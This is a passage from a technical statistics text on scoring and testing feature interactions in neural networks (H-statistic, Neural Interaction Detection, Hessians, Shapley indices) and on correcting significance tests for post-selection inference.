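where F̂ is an estimated partial dependence and i runs over the rows. H² is the share of the variance in the joint effect that the two separate effects do not capture. For x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with independent standard normal inputs, only the product remains in the numerator, and H² is 1/3. Each average takes N runs of the model, and the formula needs averages at N points. With 1,000 rows, that is a million runs for each partial dependence function, so analysts often use a subsample.

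A related statistic, Hⱼ, measures whether feature j interacts with any other feature. It compares the full model with the sum of F̂ⱼ and the partial dependence on all the other features. Friedman and Popescu compute Hⱼ first and look for the specific features that j interacts with only when Hⱼ is large.

H is exactly zero for an additive model, even when the features are correlated. For a trained model, it can be large even when the data source contains no interaction. One cause is a small denominator. In x₃ + 0.01x₁x₂, x₁ and x₂ hardly affect the output, but their whole effect is an interaction, so H²₁₂ is 1. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of the model's whole output if only influential interactions matter. In this example, that gives about 0.0001.

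Correlated features are harder to handle, because a model can fit a nonlinear effect of one feature as an interaction between that feature and a near-copy of it. Friedman and Popescu warn that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial interactions of this kind.

Partial dependence also pairs each value of x₁ with values of x₂ that rarely occur alongside it. For x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 reduces the additive gap from 0.333 to 0.004, but H² falls only from 0.333 to 0.323. The H-statistic can therefore detect an interaction that an additive fit would hide, but it also reflects the network's behavior at unusual inputs.

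H can also miss an interaction. If x₃ is independent of the other features and averages zero, the joint partial dependence of x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ on the first two features is x₁ + x₂, and H₁₂ is zero. But x₁ and x₂ interact, because their contrast equals x₃. Friedman and Popescu's three-feature version of the statistic would detect this interaction.

### Neural Interaction Detection

*Detecting Statistical Interactions From Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) presents Neural Interaction Detection (NID), a method that computes a score without running the network. NID applies to feedforward networks, in which each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Two features can interact only if both feed into a common hidden unit, because otherwise their effects are just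 added together at the output.

For a pair of features i and j, the score is

ω(i,j) = Σₛ zₛ · min(|Wₛᵢ|, |Wₛⱼ|)

where s runs over the units of the first hidden layer and Wₛᵢ is the weight from feature i to unit s. The factor zₛ measures how strongly the unit can affect the output. To compute it, the analyst multiplies the absolute weights along every path from the unit to the output and adds up the products. The minimum makes the score zero when either feature has no weight in a unit. Tsang and colleagues compared it with five other kinds of average on ten synthetic functions, and it placed the most true interactions ahead of the first false one.

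In an ordinary trained network, almost no weight is exactly zero, so almost every pair has a positive score. The absolute values also prevent units from cancelling. For example, the network

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

equals x₁ + x₂ for every input, so it contains no interaction. Its NID score is 1 from the first unit plus 1 from the second, a total of 2. The score also depends on the units of measurement, since recording a feature in grams instead of kilograms divides its weight by 1,000.

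A network can use shared units to represent main effects, which then look like interactions. Tsang and colleagues therefore added a small separate network for each feature and penalised large weights in the main network, to move the main effects out of it. They measured the AUC, the probability that an interacting pair scores higher than a non-interacting one. On a function with strong main effects, the change raised the AUC from 0.85 to 0.996. On another function it lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.70. That function contained the three-way interaction √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), which the one-feature networks learned because a sum of three parabolas, one per feature, approximates it well.

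Across the ten functions, NID averaged 0.92 with or without the extra networks, against 0.76 for the H-statistic. The comparison involves different models as well as different scores, because Tsang and colleagues computed the H-statistic on a rule-based model instead of the network. To decide how many pairs to report, they add pairs to a GAM in order of rank until its accuracy on validation data stops improving. This rule selects pairs that help prediction, but it doesn't provide an error rate.

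### Scores from second derivatives

The Hessian of a network is the table of second derivatives of its output with respect to each pair of inputs. The expected Hessian score averages the squared entry for a pair over the data, which is the criterion that Heiß and colleagues give for smooth functions:

E[(∂²f/∂xⱼ∂xₖ)²]

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and the score misses every interaction. For example, it misses the interaction between x₁ and x₂ in x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which equals the larger of the two.

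Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) solve this in *Explaining Explanations* by replacing ReLU in the trained network with a smooth approximation called SoftPlus, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)). Larger values of β bring it closer to ReLU, and the network needs no retraining. But the expected Hessian score then depends on β. When β is large, doubling it roughly doubles the score, because the sharper bend has a larger squared second derivative, although the output hardly changes. An analyst can compare scores only if they were computed with the same β.

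Janizek and colleagues also point out that the Hessian at the data points can be zero while the features interact strongly. They trained a network on "exclusive or", whose output is high when exactly one of two features is on. The network was flat around all four data points and changed only between them. Their own score, Integrated Hessians, therefore adds up second derivatives along a path from a baseline input x′ to the input x:

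Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

Here α and β are positions along the path, and this β is not the SoftPlus parameter. When the baseline had both features off, the interaction score was correctly negative for an input with both on. The scores for all pairs, including each feature paired with itself, sum to f(x) − f(x′).

That sum divides the output differently from a functional ANOVA. For f = x₁x₂ and a baseline of zero, Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ are each x₁x₂/4. The remaining half goes to Γ₁₁ and Γ₂₂, which Janizek and colleagues interpret as main effects. If the features are independent and have mean zero, functional ANOVA assigns this function no main effects.

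Both derivative scores are zero for an additive function, but differentiation magnifies small errors in a trained network. Suppose the true function is additive and the network differs from it only by the ripple 0.01 sin(20x₁) sin(20x₂). The error never exceeds 0.01, but its mixed derivative reaches 0.01 × 20² = 4. With independent standard normal inputs, the ripple's expected score is 4, compared with 1 for the product x₁x₂. Integrated Hessians has the same problem despite the integration, giving about 0.5 for the ripple and 0.25 for the product at x₁ = x₂ = 1.

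### Shapley interaction indices

The Shapley interaction index comes from game theory, where Grabisch and Roubens devised it to measure how much two players gain by cooperating. For a network, the players are its n features, and v(S) is the average output when the analyst knows only the features in the set S. The index is

Iᵢⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] · [v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{i}) − v(S∪{j}) + v(S)]

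where S runs over all sets that leave out both i and j. The second bracket is a four-cell contrast in which "present" means known and "absent" means averaged out. The weights add up to 1. They give every size of S the same total weight and divide it equally among the sets of that size.

With 20 features, each pair requires 262,144 sets, so analysts draw a random sample of them. Janizek and colleagues estimated that even with 200 samples, scoring all pairs of 500 features on 1,000 inputs would take about 1,000 hours. In their simulations with ten features, the sampled index was the only existing method that found the most important interactions about as quickly as Integrated Hessians.

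Whether the index gives false interactions depends on how the analyst averages out the unknown features. One option is to average over their distribution given the known features. For the additive function x₁ + x₂ with standard normal inputs and correlation ρ, the index is then −ρ(x₁ + x₂), the same false interaction that the functional ANOVA formulas for independent features produce. The other option is to draw the unknown features from random rows of the data, regardless of the known features. An additive function then scores zero if the analyst uses the same rows for all four terms. Like partial dependence, this option runs the network on combinations of values that may never occur together.

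All four scores have the same problem, which is that a network trained on additive data does not become exactly additive, and its errors tend to be larger where the main effects are larger. Chen and colleagues correct the scores for this. The alternative is to leave the score unchanged and find its null distribution.

### Retraining on artificial additive data

Friedman and Popescu find the null distribution with a form of bootstrap, a method that uses artificial datasets to estimate how much a statistic varies. Their procedure has five steps.

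1. Fit an additive model F_A to the observed outcomes.
2. Shuffle its residuals, the differences between the observed and fitted outcomes, and add them back to the fitted values: ỹᵢ = F_A(xᵢ) + [y_p(i) − F_A(x_p(i))], where p is a random reordering of the rows.
3. Train a new model on the artificial outcomes ỹ, with exactly the settings used for the original.
4. Compute the interaction scores of the new model.
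5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and compare the original scores with the results.

The artificial data keep the original features and their correlations, and roughly the original main effects and noise, but contain no interactions. If correlated features or overfitting produce false interactions in the original model, they should also do so in the retrained models and raise the null scores accordingly.

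Friedman and Popescu demonstrated the method on 5,000 simulated observations of 100 features, with noise whose standard deviation was half that of the true function. The outcome depended on a three-way interaction of x₁, x₂ and x₃, a two-way interaction of x₄ and x₅, a strongly curved effect of x₆, and linear effects of x₇ and x₈. They subtracted the average null score from each observed score and compared the difference with the null standard deviation. Among the ten features they examined, they found both interactions and no others, so the curved effect of x₆ did not produce a false positive. They drew the features at random from ten evenly spaced values, so the example does not test the method on correlated features.

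They used only ten null runs, which is enough to estimate an average and a rough standard deviation. With ten runs, a p-value based on counting the null scores that reach the observed score cannot be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09. Meeting a Bonferroni threshold for 1,225 pairs would require at least 24,499 runs, although every pair could use the same runs.

The test can mislead if the additive model underfits or overfits. If the true function is curved and F_A consists of straight lines, the artificial outcomes lack the curve that could produce a false interaction between correlated features in a retrained network. The null scores are then too small, and the original network's false interaction looks real. If the additive model overfits, its residuals are too small and the artificial data contain too little noise. Shuffling the residuals also assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere.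 If outcomes vary more among older patients, for example, shuffling spreads that variation over all ages.

The second step must change for yes/no outcomes, because adding residuals would not give a yes or a no. Friedman and Popescu code the outcomes as −1 and 1 and draw each new outcome as 1 with probability (1 + F_A(x))/2, cut off at 0 and 1. Apart from the cutoff, this null is additive on the probability scale. For a claim about log-odds, the analyst should fit a GAM on the log-odds scale and draw the outcomes from its probabilities.

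When these conditions are met, a small p-value is evidence of an interaction in the data source, because the same training on similar data without interactions rarely produces so high a score. Each null score requires a complete training run, which is practical for small models but not for large networks.

### Testing whether an interaction lowers the loss

To avoid the computation that retraining requires, *Look at the Loss* (Finkelstein, Shrikumar and Kundaje, 2020) looks for a test that works on a network already trained. It studies how proteins called transcription factors bind to DNA. Each protein recognises a short pattern, or motif, and networks trained on DNA sequences often seem to show that two motifs interact.

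They simulated 100,000 sequences, each 100 letters long, and used half for training and half for testing. A quarter of the sequences contained only the motif of the protein GATA1, a quarter only the motif of TAL1, a quarter both and a quarter neither. They computed a total binding strength q from the motifs. In the negative control the expected measurement was 100q, so the motifs did not interact. In the positive control it was 60q^(3/2), so two motifs together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. They trained 45 networks for each control, using three architectures, three levels of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and five random starting points.

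For 7,971 test sequences with a clear copy of both motifs, they replaced one motif or both with random letters and computed the four-cell contrast. They first tried a null distribution from earlier studies, the contrasts at the same positions in shuffled sequences. Against this null, all 45 networks in the negative control had significant interactions. Shuffling destroys the motifs and therefore removes the main effects. The networks made their largest interaction errors where the main effects were large, so the null contained almost none of the errors it was meant to represent. Retraining a network on shuffled outcomes would have the same problem.

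Finkelstein and colleagues then tested whether the interaction improved the predictions. For each test sequence, they computed the loss (the prediction error) with the network's prediction f and again with f minus the contrast. If the interaction is real, removing it should increase the loss. They compared the losses using a paired Wilcoxon test, which matches the two losses for each sequence, and an unpaired Mann–Whitney test, which does not. Both tests detected an interaction in all 45 networks in the positive control, but their results differed in the negative control.

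| Test | False positives without padding | False positives with padding |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast compared with shuffled sequences | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Paired loss test | 1 of 45 | 19 of 45 |
| Unpaired loss test | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Loss change compared with random positions | 0 of 45 | 14 of 45 |

Padding adds zeros to the ends of a sequence so that the network can recognise motifs there. Finkelstein and colleagues introduced it because networks without padding predicted strong false interactions near the ends. Padding removed that pattern, but the paired test then gave far more false positives.

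The reason seems to be that the interactions compensated for errors in the networks' main effects. Suppose each motif really adds 100 counts, but a network predicts 95 for each motif alone and 200 for both. Its contrast is 200 − 95 − 95 = 10. Removing this would change the prediction for both motifs from 200, which is correct, to 190. The paired test therefore counts the interaction as useful, but it is useful only because the main effects are wrong. A fairer comparison would refit the main effects after removing the interaction.

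The unpaired test had a perfect record, but the experiment does not show whether it would find a weak interaction. Losses differ greatly between sequences, so a test that ignores the pairing cannot detect small improvements. When Finkelstein and colleagues pooled the 19 padded networks that had failed the paired test, the unpaired p-value was 0.062 and the paired one was below 10⁻⁴⁷. With more data, the unpaired test might have flagged them too. The positive control also required little sensitivity. A clear motif contributes about 1 to q, so one motif gives roughly 60 counts and both give 170. The contrast is about 50, while random noise at 170 counts has a standard deviation of 13. Finkelstein and colleagues caution that the unpaired test's success may not carry over to other settings, and they advise checking that an interaction improves the loss in several architectures.

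Their experiment also has a problem because it trained the networks on one scale and measured interactions on another. They trained the networks on a transformed count, 2√(count + 3/8), to even out the noise, then converted the predictions back to counts before computing the contrast. Counts of 0, 100, 100 and 200 are additive, but their transformed values have a contrast of about −10.5. The networks had to learn this negative interaction accurately to appear additive in counts, and any error in learning it became a false interaction. The size of the false interactions rose with the networks' overall prediction error, with a rank correlation of 0.78 in the unpadded case.

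A significant result on the loss test shows that an interaction helps one network predict new data. Because the test uses observed outcomes, its result tells us more directly about the data source than any score computed from the network alone. But unlike the additive-model bootstrap, the loss test does not check whether the same training would produce such an interaction from additive data.

### Comparing with randomised networks

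A third kind of null distribution comes from networks with the same architecture but random weights in place of the learned ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, recommends this method for explanations of neural networks in general. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing many regions.

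The paper repeats the experiment on 300 sentences from film reviews, using the language model BERT with random weights, so the network had learned nothing about reviews. Averaged activations in several layers still correlated with whether a review was positive, at p < 0.05. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted this better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would probably remove the correlations.

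A correction does not help when the random network actually carries information about its input. In a larger experiment with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only those on the middle layers beat the copies. The words themselves carry much of the relevant information, and some of it survives random processing.

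To test a score T in this way, the analyst computes it on the trained network and on B randomised networks:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as T) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the observed score as one of the B + 1 candidates. If the trained network were just another random network, it would have the highest score with probability at most 1/(B + 1), apart from ties. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.048 for B = 20 and 0.0099 for B = 100. The error rate is correct for any B, but a larger B gives finer p-values and more power. The formula holds only approximately for the additive-model bootstrap, because the analyst has to estimate the additive model. The random-weight null also takes much less compute, because its networks need no training.

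It is also a much weaker test of an interaction. A small p-value means that the trained network scores higher than random weights do. Consider

10 ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 10 ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

which equals 10(x₁ + x₂) and contains no interaction. Its NID score is 20. Networks of the same shape with random weights between −1 and 1 cannot score above 2, so 100 of them would give p = 0.0099 for a perfectly additive function. The opposite error is possible too, because random networks contain interactions of their own, and a real but weak interaction may not exceed them. The experiments in *Dead Salmons* concern probes, and how well the test works for interaction scores is an open question.

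*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- **Estimation error:** the result varies with the random seed, the dataset or the settings, or lacks a correction for multiple tests.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when an additive surrogate describes a network with strong interactions.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
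- **Mismatch between estimand and claim:** the analyst measured one thing and made a claim about another, such as measuring a network and reporting a fact about patients.

Ordinary statistical practice reduces estimation error, and a suitable null exposes much of the mismatch, but more null runs don't resolve non-identifiability. In the paper's example, two parts inside a network, A and B, both copy the same yes/no input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. On normal inputs, either part alone explains the output perfectly. The additive rule (A + B)/2 fits just as well, although the true rule has a contrast of −1. To tell the two rules apart, the analyst has to force A to 1 and B to 0, which gives 1 under the true rule and ½ under the additive one. This is easy to do inside a network, but not with the records of patients who always take two drugs together.

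### Matching the null to the claim

Suppose a network that predicts bleeding gives H = 0.30 for drugs A and B. All 100 randomised networks score lower, so p = 1/101, or 0.0099. The analyst then retrains the network on 100 artificial datasets from an additive model, and 40 of the new networks score 0.30 or more, so p = 41/101, or 0.41. The original network scores higher than networks with random weights, but training often produces a score this high even when the drugs do not interact. The analyst therefore has no good evidence that the drugs interact in patients.

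| Claim | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| This network contains an interaction | The contrast, computed directly; no null needed |
| Training raised the score above that of random weights | Randomised networks |
| The interaction helps this network predict new cases | The loss test on held-out outcomes |
| The data source contains an interaction | The additive-model bootstrap, with a well-fitting additive model |

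None of these tests shows that the training procedure reliably produces the interaction, because each starts from a single score or a single trained network. Finkelstein and colleagues trained 45 networks per control. Among the padded networks without a true interaction, even the sign of the average contrast varied between networks.

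## Correcting for having searched the data first

Analysts usually score every pair of features, pick the highest-scoring pair and test it on the same data. The ordinary p-value is then too small, because it is calculated as if the analyst would have tested this pair whatever the data had shown. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) reviews the methods that correct for this selection, known as selective or post-selection inference.

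Most of these methods need a test statistic with a known distribution. The simplest is z, the estimated interaction divided by its standard error. The estimate could be the coefficient of a product term in a regression on observed outcomes. Without an interaction, z roughly follows the standard normal distribution, so |z| exceeds 1.96 in about 5% of datasets. Scores computed from a network, such as the H-statistic, have no standard distribution.

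### The strongest of 435 pairs

Thirty features form 435 pairs. If none of them interact and the tests are independent, about 22 pairs will still have |z| above 1.96. The chance that all 435 values of |z| are at most m is P(|Z| ≤ m)⁴³⁵, where Z is a standard normal variable. This equals one half when m is about 3.16, so in half of all such datasets the strongest pair has |z| above 3.16 and an ordinary p-value below 0.0016. An analyst who tests only the strongest pair at the 5% level will report an interaction almost every time.

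The search also inflates the estimated size of the effect. Neufeld and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets in which several candidates had no real effect, and computed an ordinary 90% confidence interval for whichever candidate had the highest estimate. Fewer than 1% of these intervals contained the true value. When one candidate had a strong effect, 89% of the intervals contained it, because the same candidate had the highest estimate almost every time and so the search made little difference.

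The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by 435, which raises the required |z| to about 3.86. It applies even if the analyst tests only the strongest pair, since any of the 435 could have been the strongest. It is valid however the tests depend on each other, but it is stricter than necessary when they are strongly correlated, as tests of pairs that share a feature may be.

An analyst who wants a list of candidates can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate at a chosen level q:

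1. Sort the 435 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/435.
3. Report the first k pairs.

With 435 pairs and q = 0.1, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure reports a pair that is the only one with a small p-value if that p-value is 0.00023 or less. If ten pairs have p-values of 0.0023 or less, it reports all ten. The procedure controls the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence. Under arbitrary dependence, the analyst can divide q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/435, or about 6.65, but this loses much of the gain over Bonferroni.

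The additive-model bootstrap can correct network scores for this search. The analyst records the highest score among all pairs in each null run, then compares the highest observed score with these maxima. Nineteen null runs are enough to reach p = 0.05, far fewer than separate Bonferroni-corrected tests of each pair would need. A small p-value only justifies rejecting the hypothesis that the data source is fully additive. To attribute the result to the top pair, the analyst has to assume that no other interaction raised that pair's score.

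### Conditioning on the selection event

A different approach compares the result only with datasets that would have led to the same test. Suppose an analyst tests a pair only if z exceeds 2, and observes z = 2.5. The ordinary one-sided p-value is 0.006. But without an interaction, z exceeds 2 in only 2.3% of datasets, and the analyst runs no test in the others. Given the selection event, z > 2, the p-value is

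P(Z ≥ 2.5) / P(Z > 2) = 0.006 / 0.023 ≈ 0.27

More than a quarter of the non-interacting pairs that pass the cut-off have a z-score of 2.5 or higher, so the result is unremarkable. A conditional p-value of 0.05 would require a z-score of about 3.05.

Testing each pair conditional on its having passed the cut-off corrects for the cut-off but not for the number of pairs that pass it. Of 435 pairs without interactions, about ten will have z above 2, and testing each at a conditional 5% gives a 39% chance of at least one false positive. If the analyst also applies Bonferroni to the ten, the required z rises to about 3.7, the same as for a one-sided Bonferroni test of all 435 pairs.

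Bonferroni limits errors over all datasets, while a conditional method limits them among the datasets that led to the same choice. Neufeld and colleagues show the difference with an example in which one candidate has a true mean of 4 and the others have a mean of 0. Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals contained the selected candidate's true mean in 98% of all datasets, but in only 81% of those where a candidate with mean 0 was selected. Uncorrected intervals never contained it in those cases. They therefore prefer conditional guarantees, although they accept that others may disagree and that conditioning sometimes leaves almost no power. Bonferroni is adequate for a claim that some pair interacts, but the argument for conditioning is stronger when the analyst will act on the estimated size of the selected interaction.

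### The polyhedral method

*Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2016) made conditioning practical for the lasso, a common way of choosing variables. The lasso is a regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The analyst keeps the remaining variables, which can include products of features.

The method assumes that the outcomes y are independent and normal with the same known variance. Lee and colleagues proved that the lasso picks a particular set of variables, with particular signs, exactly when y satisfies a list of linear inequalities. Geometrically, such a list describes a region with flat sides, called a polyhedron. Any estimated coefficient is a weighted sum of the outcomes. The method splits y into this estimate and a remainder that is independent of it, and holds the remainder at its observed value. The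 inequalities then reduce to a lower limit a and an upper limit b for the estimate, which follows a normal distribution cut off at those limits:

F(x) = [Φ((x − μ)/σ) − Φ((a − μ)/σ)] / [Φ((b − μ)/σ) − Φ((a − μ)/σ)]

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, x the estimate, σ its standard error and μ the true value being estimated. Setting μ to zero gives a one-sided p-value of 1 − F(x). With x = 2.5, σ = 1, a = 2 and no upper limit, the p-value is again 0.27.

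The same formula applies when an analyst tests whichever pair has the highest z. The inequalities require that no other z be higher, so if the tests are independent, a is the second-highest z. If the highest z is 4, the p-value is 0.033 when the second-highest is 3.1, but 0.66 when it is 3.9. A one-sided Bonferroni correction over 435 pairs gives 0.014 in both cases. *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures* (2014) applies the truncation result to methods that build a regression step by step.

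A confidence interval consists of all values of μ for which F(x) lies between 0.025 and 0.975. In the example with the cut-off at 2, an estimate of 4 gives an interval from 1.6 to 6.0, close to the ordinary interval of 2.0 to 6.0. An estimate of 2.5 gives an interval from −5.0 to 4.3, much wider than the ordinary interval of 0.5 to 4.5, because, as Lee and colleagues explain, many different means are consistent with an estimate close to a cut-off.

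*On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints* (Kivaranovic and Leeb, 2018) proves that the expected length of the interval is infinite whenever the permitted values have an upper or a lower bound. If they extend without limit in both directions, the length is bounded. If the analyst had instead decided to test whenever |z| exceeds 2, the estimate of 2.5 would give an interval from −0.4 to 4.3, and no interval could be longer than 6.1. A true mean of −5 would nearly always produce a strongly negative z, which the analyst would also test under this two-sided rule, so a result of +2.5 is strong evidence against such a mean. The one-sided rule discards negative results, so the same result is weaker evidence under that rule.

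For the lasso, conditioning on the signs of the coefficients saves computation but always makes the expected length of the confidence intervals infinite. Kivaranovic and Leeb found that the expected length is usually still infinite without conditioning on the signs, except when the lasso keeps almost all or almost none of the variables. Most intervals can still be short, because a few extremely long ones are enough to make the average infinite. The 99.9th percentile of length is roughly ten times the 99th.

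Lee and colleagues also tried the method on a diabetes dataset, where the lasso selected four variables. For the strong effects, the conditional intervals were about as narrow as the ordinary ones. The variable S3 was significant in the ordinary analysis but not after correction, and it was also not significant under two other valid methods.

The main limitation of selective tests is that a researcher must describe the selection rule mathematically and derive the distribution for it. Someone who looked through plots until a pair seemed interesting cannot do this. Training a network is also hard to express as a list of inequalities, although researchers have built selective tests for some interaction searches and network explanations.

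### Splitting the data

In data splitting, the analyst searches one part of the data for a pair of features to test, then tests that pair on the rest with an ordinary method. If the two parts are independent, the test's guarantee holds conditional on the pair chosen, and the search can be informal because the analyst doesn't have to describe how it chose the pair.

For a claim about the data source, the analyst must set the test part aside before training the network, because a network trained on those outcomes may have learned their chance patterns. For a claim about one trained network, the test part can be new inputs. These are often easy to get, so splitting has little downside.

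When outcomes are scarce, splitting the data greatly reduces power. Intervals from half the data are √2 times as wide, and the search is less reliable. Suppose the tests are independent and one of the 435 pairs interacts strongly enough that its z averages 4 on the full data. A Bonferroni test on the full data detects it 56% of the time. After an even split, its z averages 2.83 in each half. It is the strongest pair in the search half only about 36% of the time. When it is, it passes the test in the other half 81% of the time, so the overall chance of detecting it is about 29%. Carrying forward the ten strongest pairs and testing each at 0.005 raises this to about 36%. In this example, Bonferroni on the full data is better if the analyst can list all the tests in advance.

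Splitting the data can also fail when a combination of features is rare. If 12 patients take both drugs, the test half may contain only three or four of them. Neufeld and colleagues saw an extreme case of this in simulations with regression trees, which divide the data into groups by feature values. Some groups found in the search part had no members in the test part, so their confidence intervals were infinitely wide.

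Data carving recovers some of the information lost by splitting. The analyst still chooses the pair using one part of the data, but then tests it on all the data, conditioning on the choice. This is more powerful than splitting, but the conditional distribution can be hard to compute, and Neufeld and colleagues note that software is not readily available.

### Adding noise

Another option is to add random noise to the data before the search and then test on the original data, conditional on what the noisy search selected. The noise makes the selection depend less on the original z, so the correction is smaller.

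In the earlier example, suppose the analyst tests a pair if z plus normal noise exceeds 2, and a pair with z = 2.5 passes. The conditional p-value, which was 0.27 without noise, falls to about 0.16 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and about 0.06 if it has a standard deviation of 1. But the noise also makes the search worse. With the larger noise, 7.9% of non-interacting pairs pass the cut-off instead of 2.3%, so the analyst would have about 34 false candidates among 435 pairs instead of ten.

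Neufeld and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 simulated datasets at each of three signal strengths. Each dataset had 200 observations and 20 features, and the outcome depended on combinations such as x₁ below zero with x₂ above zero. All the corrected methods reached their intended coverage of 90%. Conditioning without added noise found the true groups most accurately, but its intervals could be extremely wide when the signal was weak. At the same search accuracy, the randomised method gave narrower intervals than splitting. But like conditioning without added noise, it needs a separate derivation for each selection rule.

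### Thinning and fission

Data thinning also uses noise, but it divides every outcome into two independent parts. For a normal outcome Y with known variance σ², the analyst chooses a fraction ε, draws noise ζ with mean zero and variance ε(1 − ε)σ², and computes

Y_search = εY + ζ

Y_test = (1 − ε)Y − ζ

The two parts add up to Y. Their covariance is zero because Y contributes ε(1 − ε)σ² and the noise contributes −ε(1 − ε)σ². For normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so the analyst can search the first part freely and run an ordinary test on the second. The fraction ε is the share of the information used for the search.

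Thinning keeps every patient in both parts of the data, so a rare drug combination cannot be missing from the test. In the simulations with regression trees, searching worked about as well with thinning as with splitting, and thinning never produced an infinite interval. But thinning requires the analyst to specify the noise distribution correctly, including its variance, while splitting requires only independent observations. Versions of thinning exist for counts and several other kinds of data, but not for single yes/no outcomes such as whether a patient bled.

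Data fission extends the idea to such outcomes by allowing the two parts to be dependent. The test then uses the distribution of the second part given the first. This distribution does not depend on how the analyst searched, so the analyst does not have to describe the search. However, Neufeld and colleagues warn that the distribution can mix the quantity of interest with other unknowns in ways that make the test difficult, and standard software cannot handle it.

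### Covering every possible selection

Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, take the opposite approach to conditioning. They widen every interval enough to cover any way of choosing among a set of linear regressions. The method, called PoSI, starts from the fact that a coefficient depends on which other variables are in the model. With p candidate variables there are up to p·2^(p−1) coefficients, or 5,120 for ten variables. For each one, t is the error of the estimate divided by its standard error. PoSI finds the constant K that satisfies

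P(max |t| ≤ K) ≥ 0.95

where the maximum runs over every coefficient in every model. The interval is the estimate plus or minus K standard errors. Since no choice of model can produce a |t| above the maximum, the guarantee holds for every method of selection. The worst case is what Berk and colleagues call "significance hunting", which means picking the model that contains the most significant coefficient.

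The constant K depends on the correlations between variables. For 20 variables and a known noise variance, K lies between about 3.0, when the variables are uncorrelated, and 5.6, the limit that protects every possible linear combination. For a large number of variables p, K grows at a rate between √(2 log p) and √p. *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection* (2013) gives 0.866√p as the upper rate and shows that K can be much smaller if the analyst considers only small models. In the diabetes data, PoSI intervals were 1.36 times as wide as ordinary ones, slightly narrower than those from splitting.

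K generally has no formula, and exact simulation was practical only up to about 20 variables when Berk and colleagues wrote. Thirty features and their 435 pairwise products make 465 variables. But the analyst can limit the set of models before looking at the outcomes. If every model contains all 30 features and one product, and the analyst tests only the product, there are 435 coefficients to correct for. With a known noise variance, K then cannot exceed the Bonferroni value of 3.86.

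PoSI also works with selection methods that are hard to condition on. *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* (2020) gives the example of a lasso with a penalty tuned on the data, though it notes that PoSI existed only for continuous outcomes. *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability* (2020) instead finds a constant for one specified selection method. This can reduce the correction when the method's choice does not depend heavily on details of the data.

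### Choosing a method

| Method | Guarantee | Main cost | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Limits the chance of any false positive | Misses weak interactions | A fixed list of pairs and a firm claim |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Limits the average share of false findings | Single findings remain uncertain | A list for follow-up |
| Conditioning | Valid for the pair selected | Very wide intervals near a cut-off | A simple, recorded rule and a clear winner |
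| Splitting | Valid for the pair selected | Loses data in both steps | Plentiful data, or an informal search |
| Added noise | Valid for the pair selected | A less accurate search, and a special derivation | A recorded rule and close competitors |
| Thinning | Valid for the pair selected | Needs a correct noise model | Rare combinations, or counts |
| Fission | Valid for the pair selected | Difficult tests | Data that thinning cannot divide |
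| PoSI | Covers any choice within a stated set of models | Wide intervals and heavy computation | Linear models and an unrecorded search |

### Errors that remain

A test on split data stays valid even if the analyst made unrecorded choices on the search part, and PoSI stays valid if those choices were within its stated set of models. No method corrects for choices outside the search it accounts for. For example, after seeing the test result, an analyst might switch from log-odds to probabilities, exclude some patients, or draw a new split because the first showed no significant interaction. Trying five splits and reporting the best can raise the false-positive rate from 5% to as much as 25%. The analyst can prevent this by fixing the scale, the exclusions and the split before looking at the test data.

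A wrong noise model can undo the correction. If the true variance is twice the value used for thinning and ε is ½, the two parts have a correlation of 1/3, so a chance pattern in the search part tends to reappear in the test part. Neufeld and colleagues found signs of this in gene-activity counts from cells of a single type. They divided the cells into two artificial clusters and tested 1,000 genes for differences between them. Thinning produced too many small p-values, probably because its assumptions about the counts were wrong, and fission did only slightly better. Conditioning performed well even though its normality assumption was certainly false. However, it performed much worse after small changes in how they prepared the dataset.

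Splitting the data depends less on a noise model, but it doesn't correct a bad baseline. If the analyst fits a linear model to outcomes that are additive only in log-odds, the same false interaction can appear in both halves.

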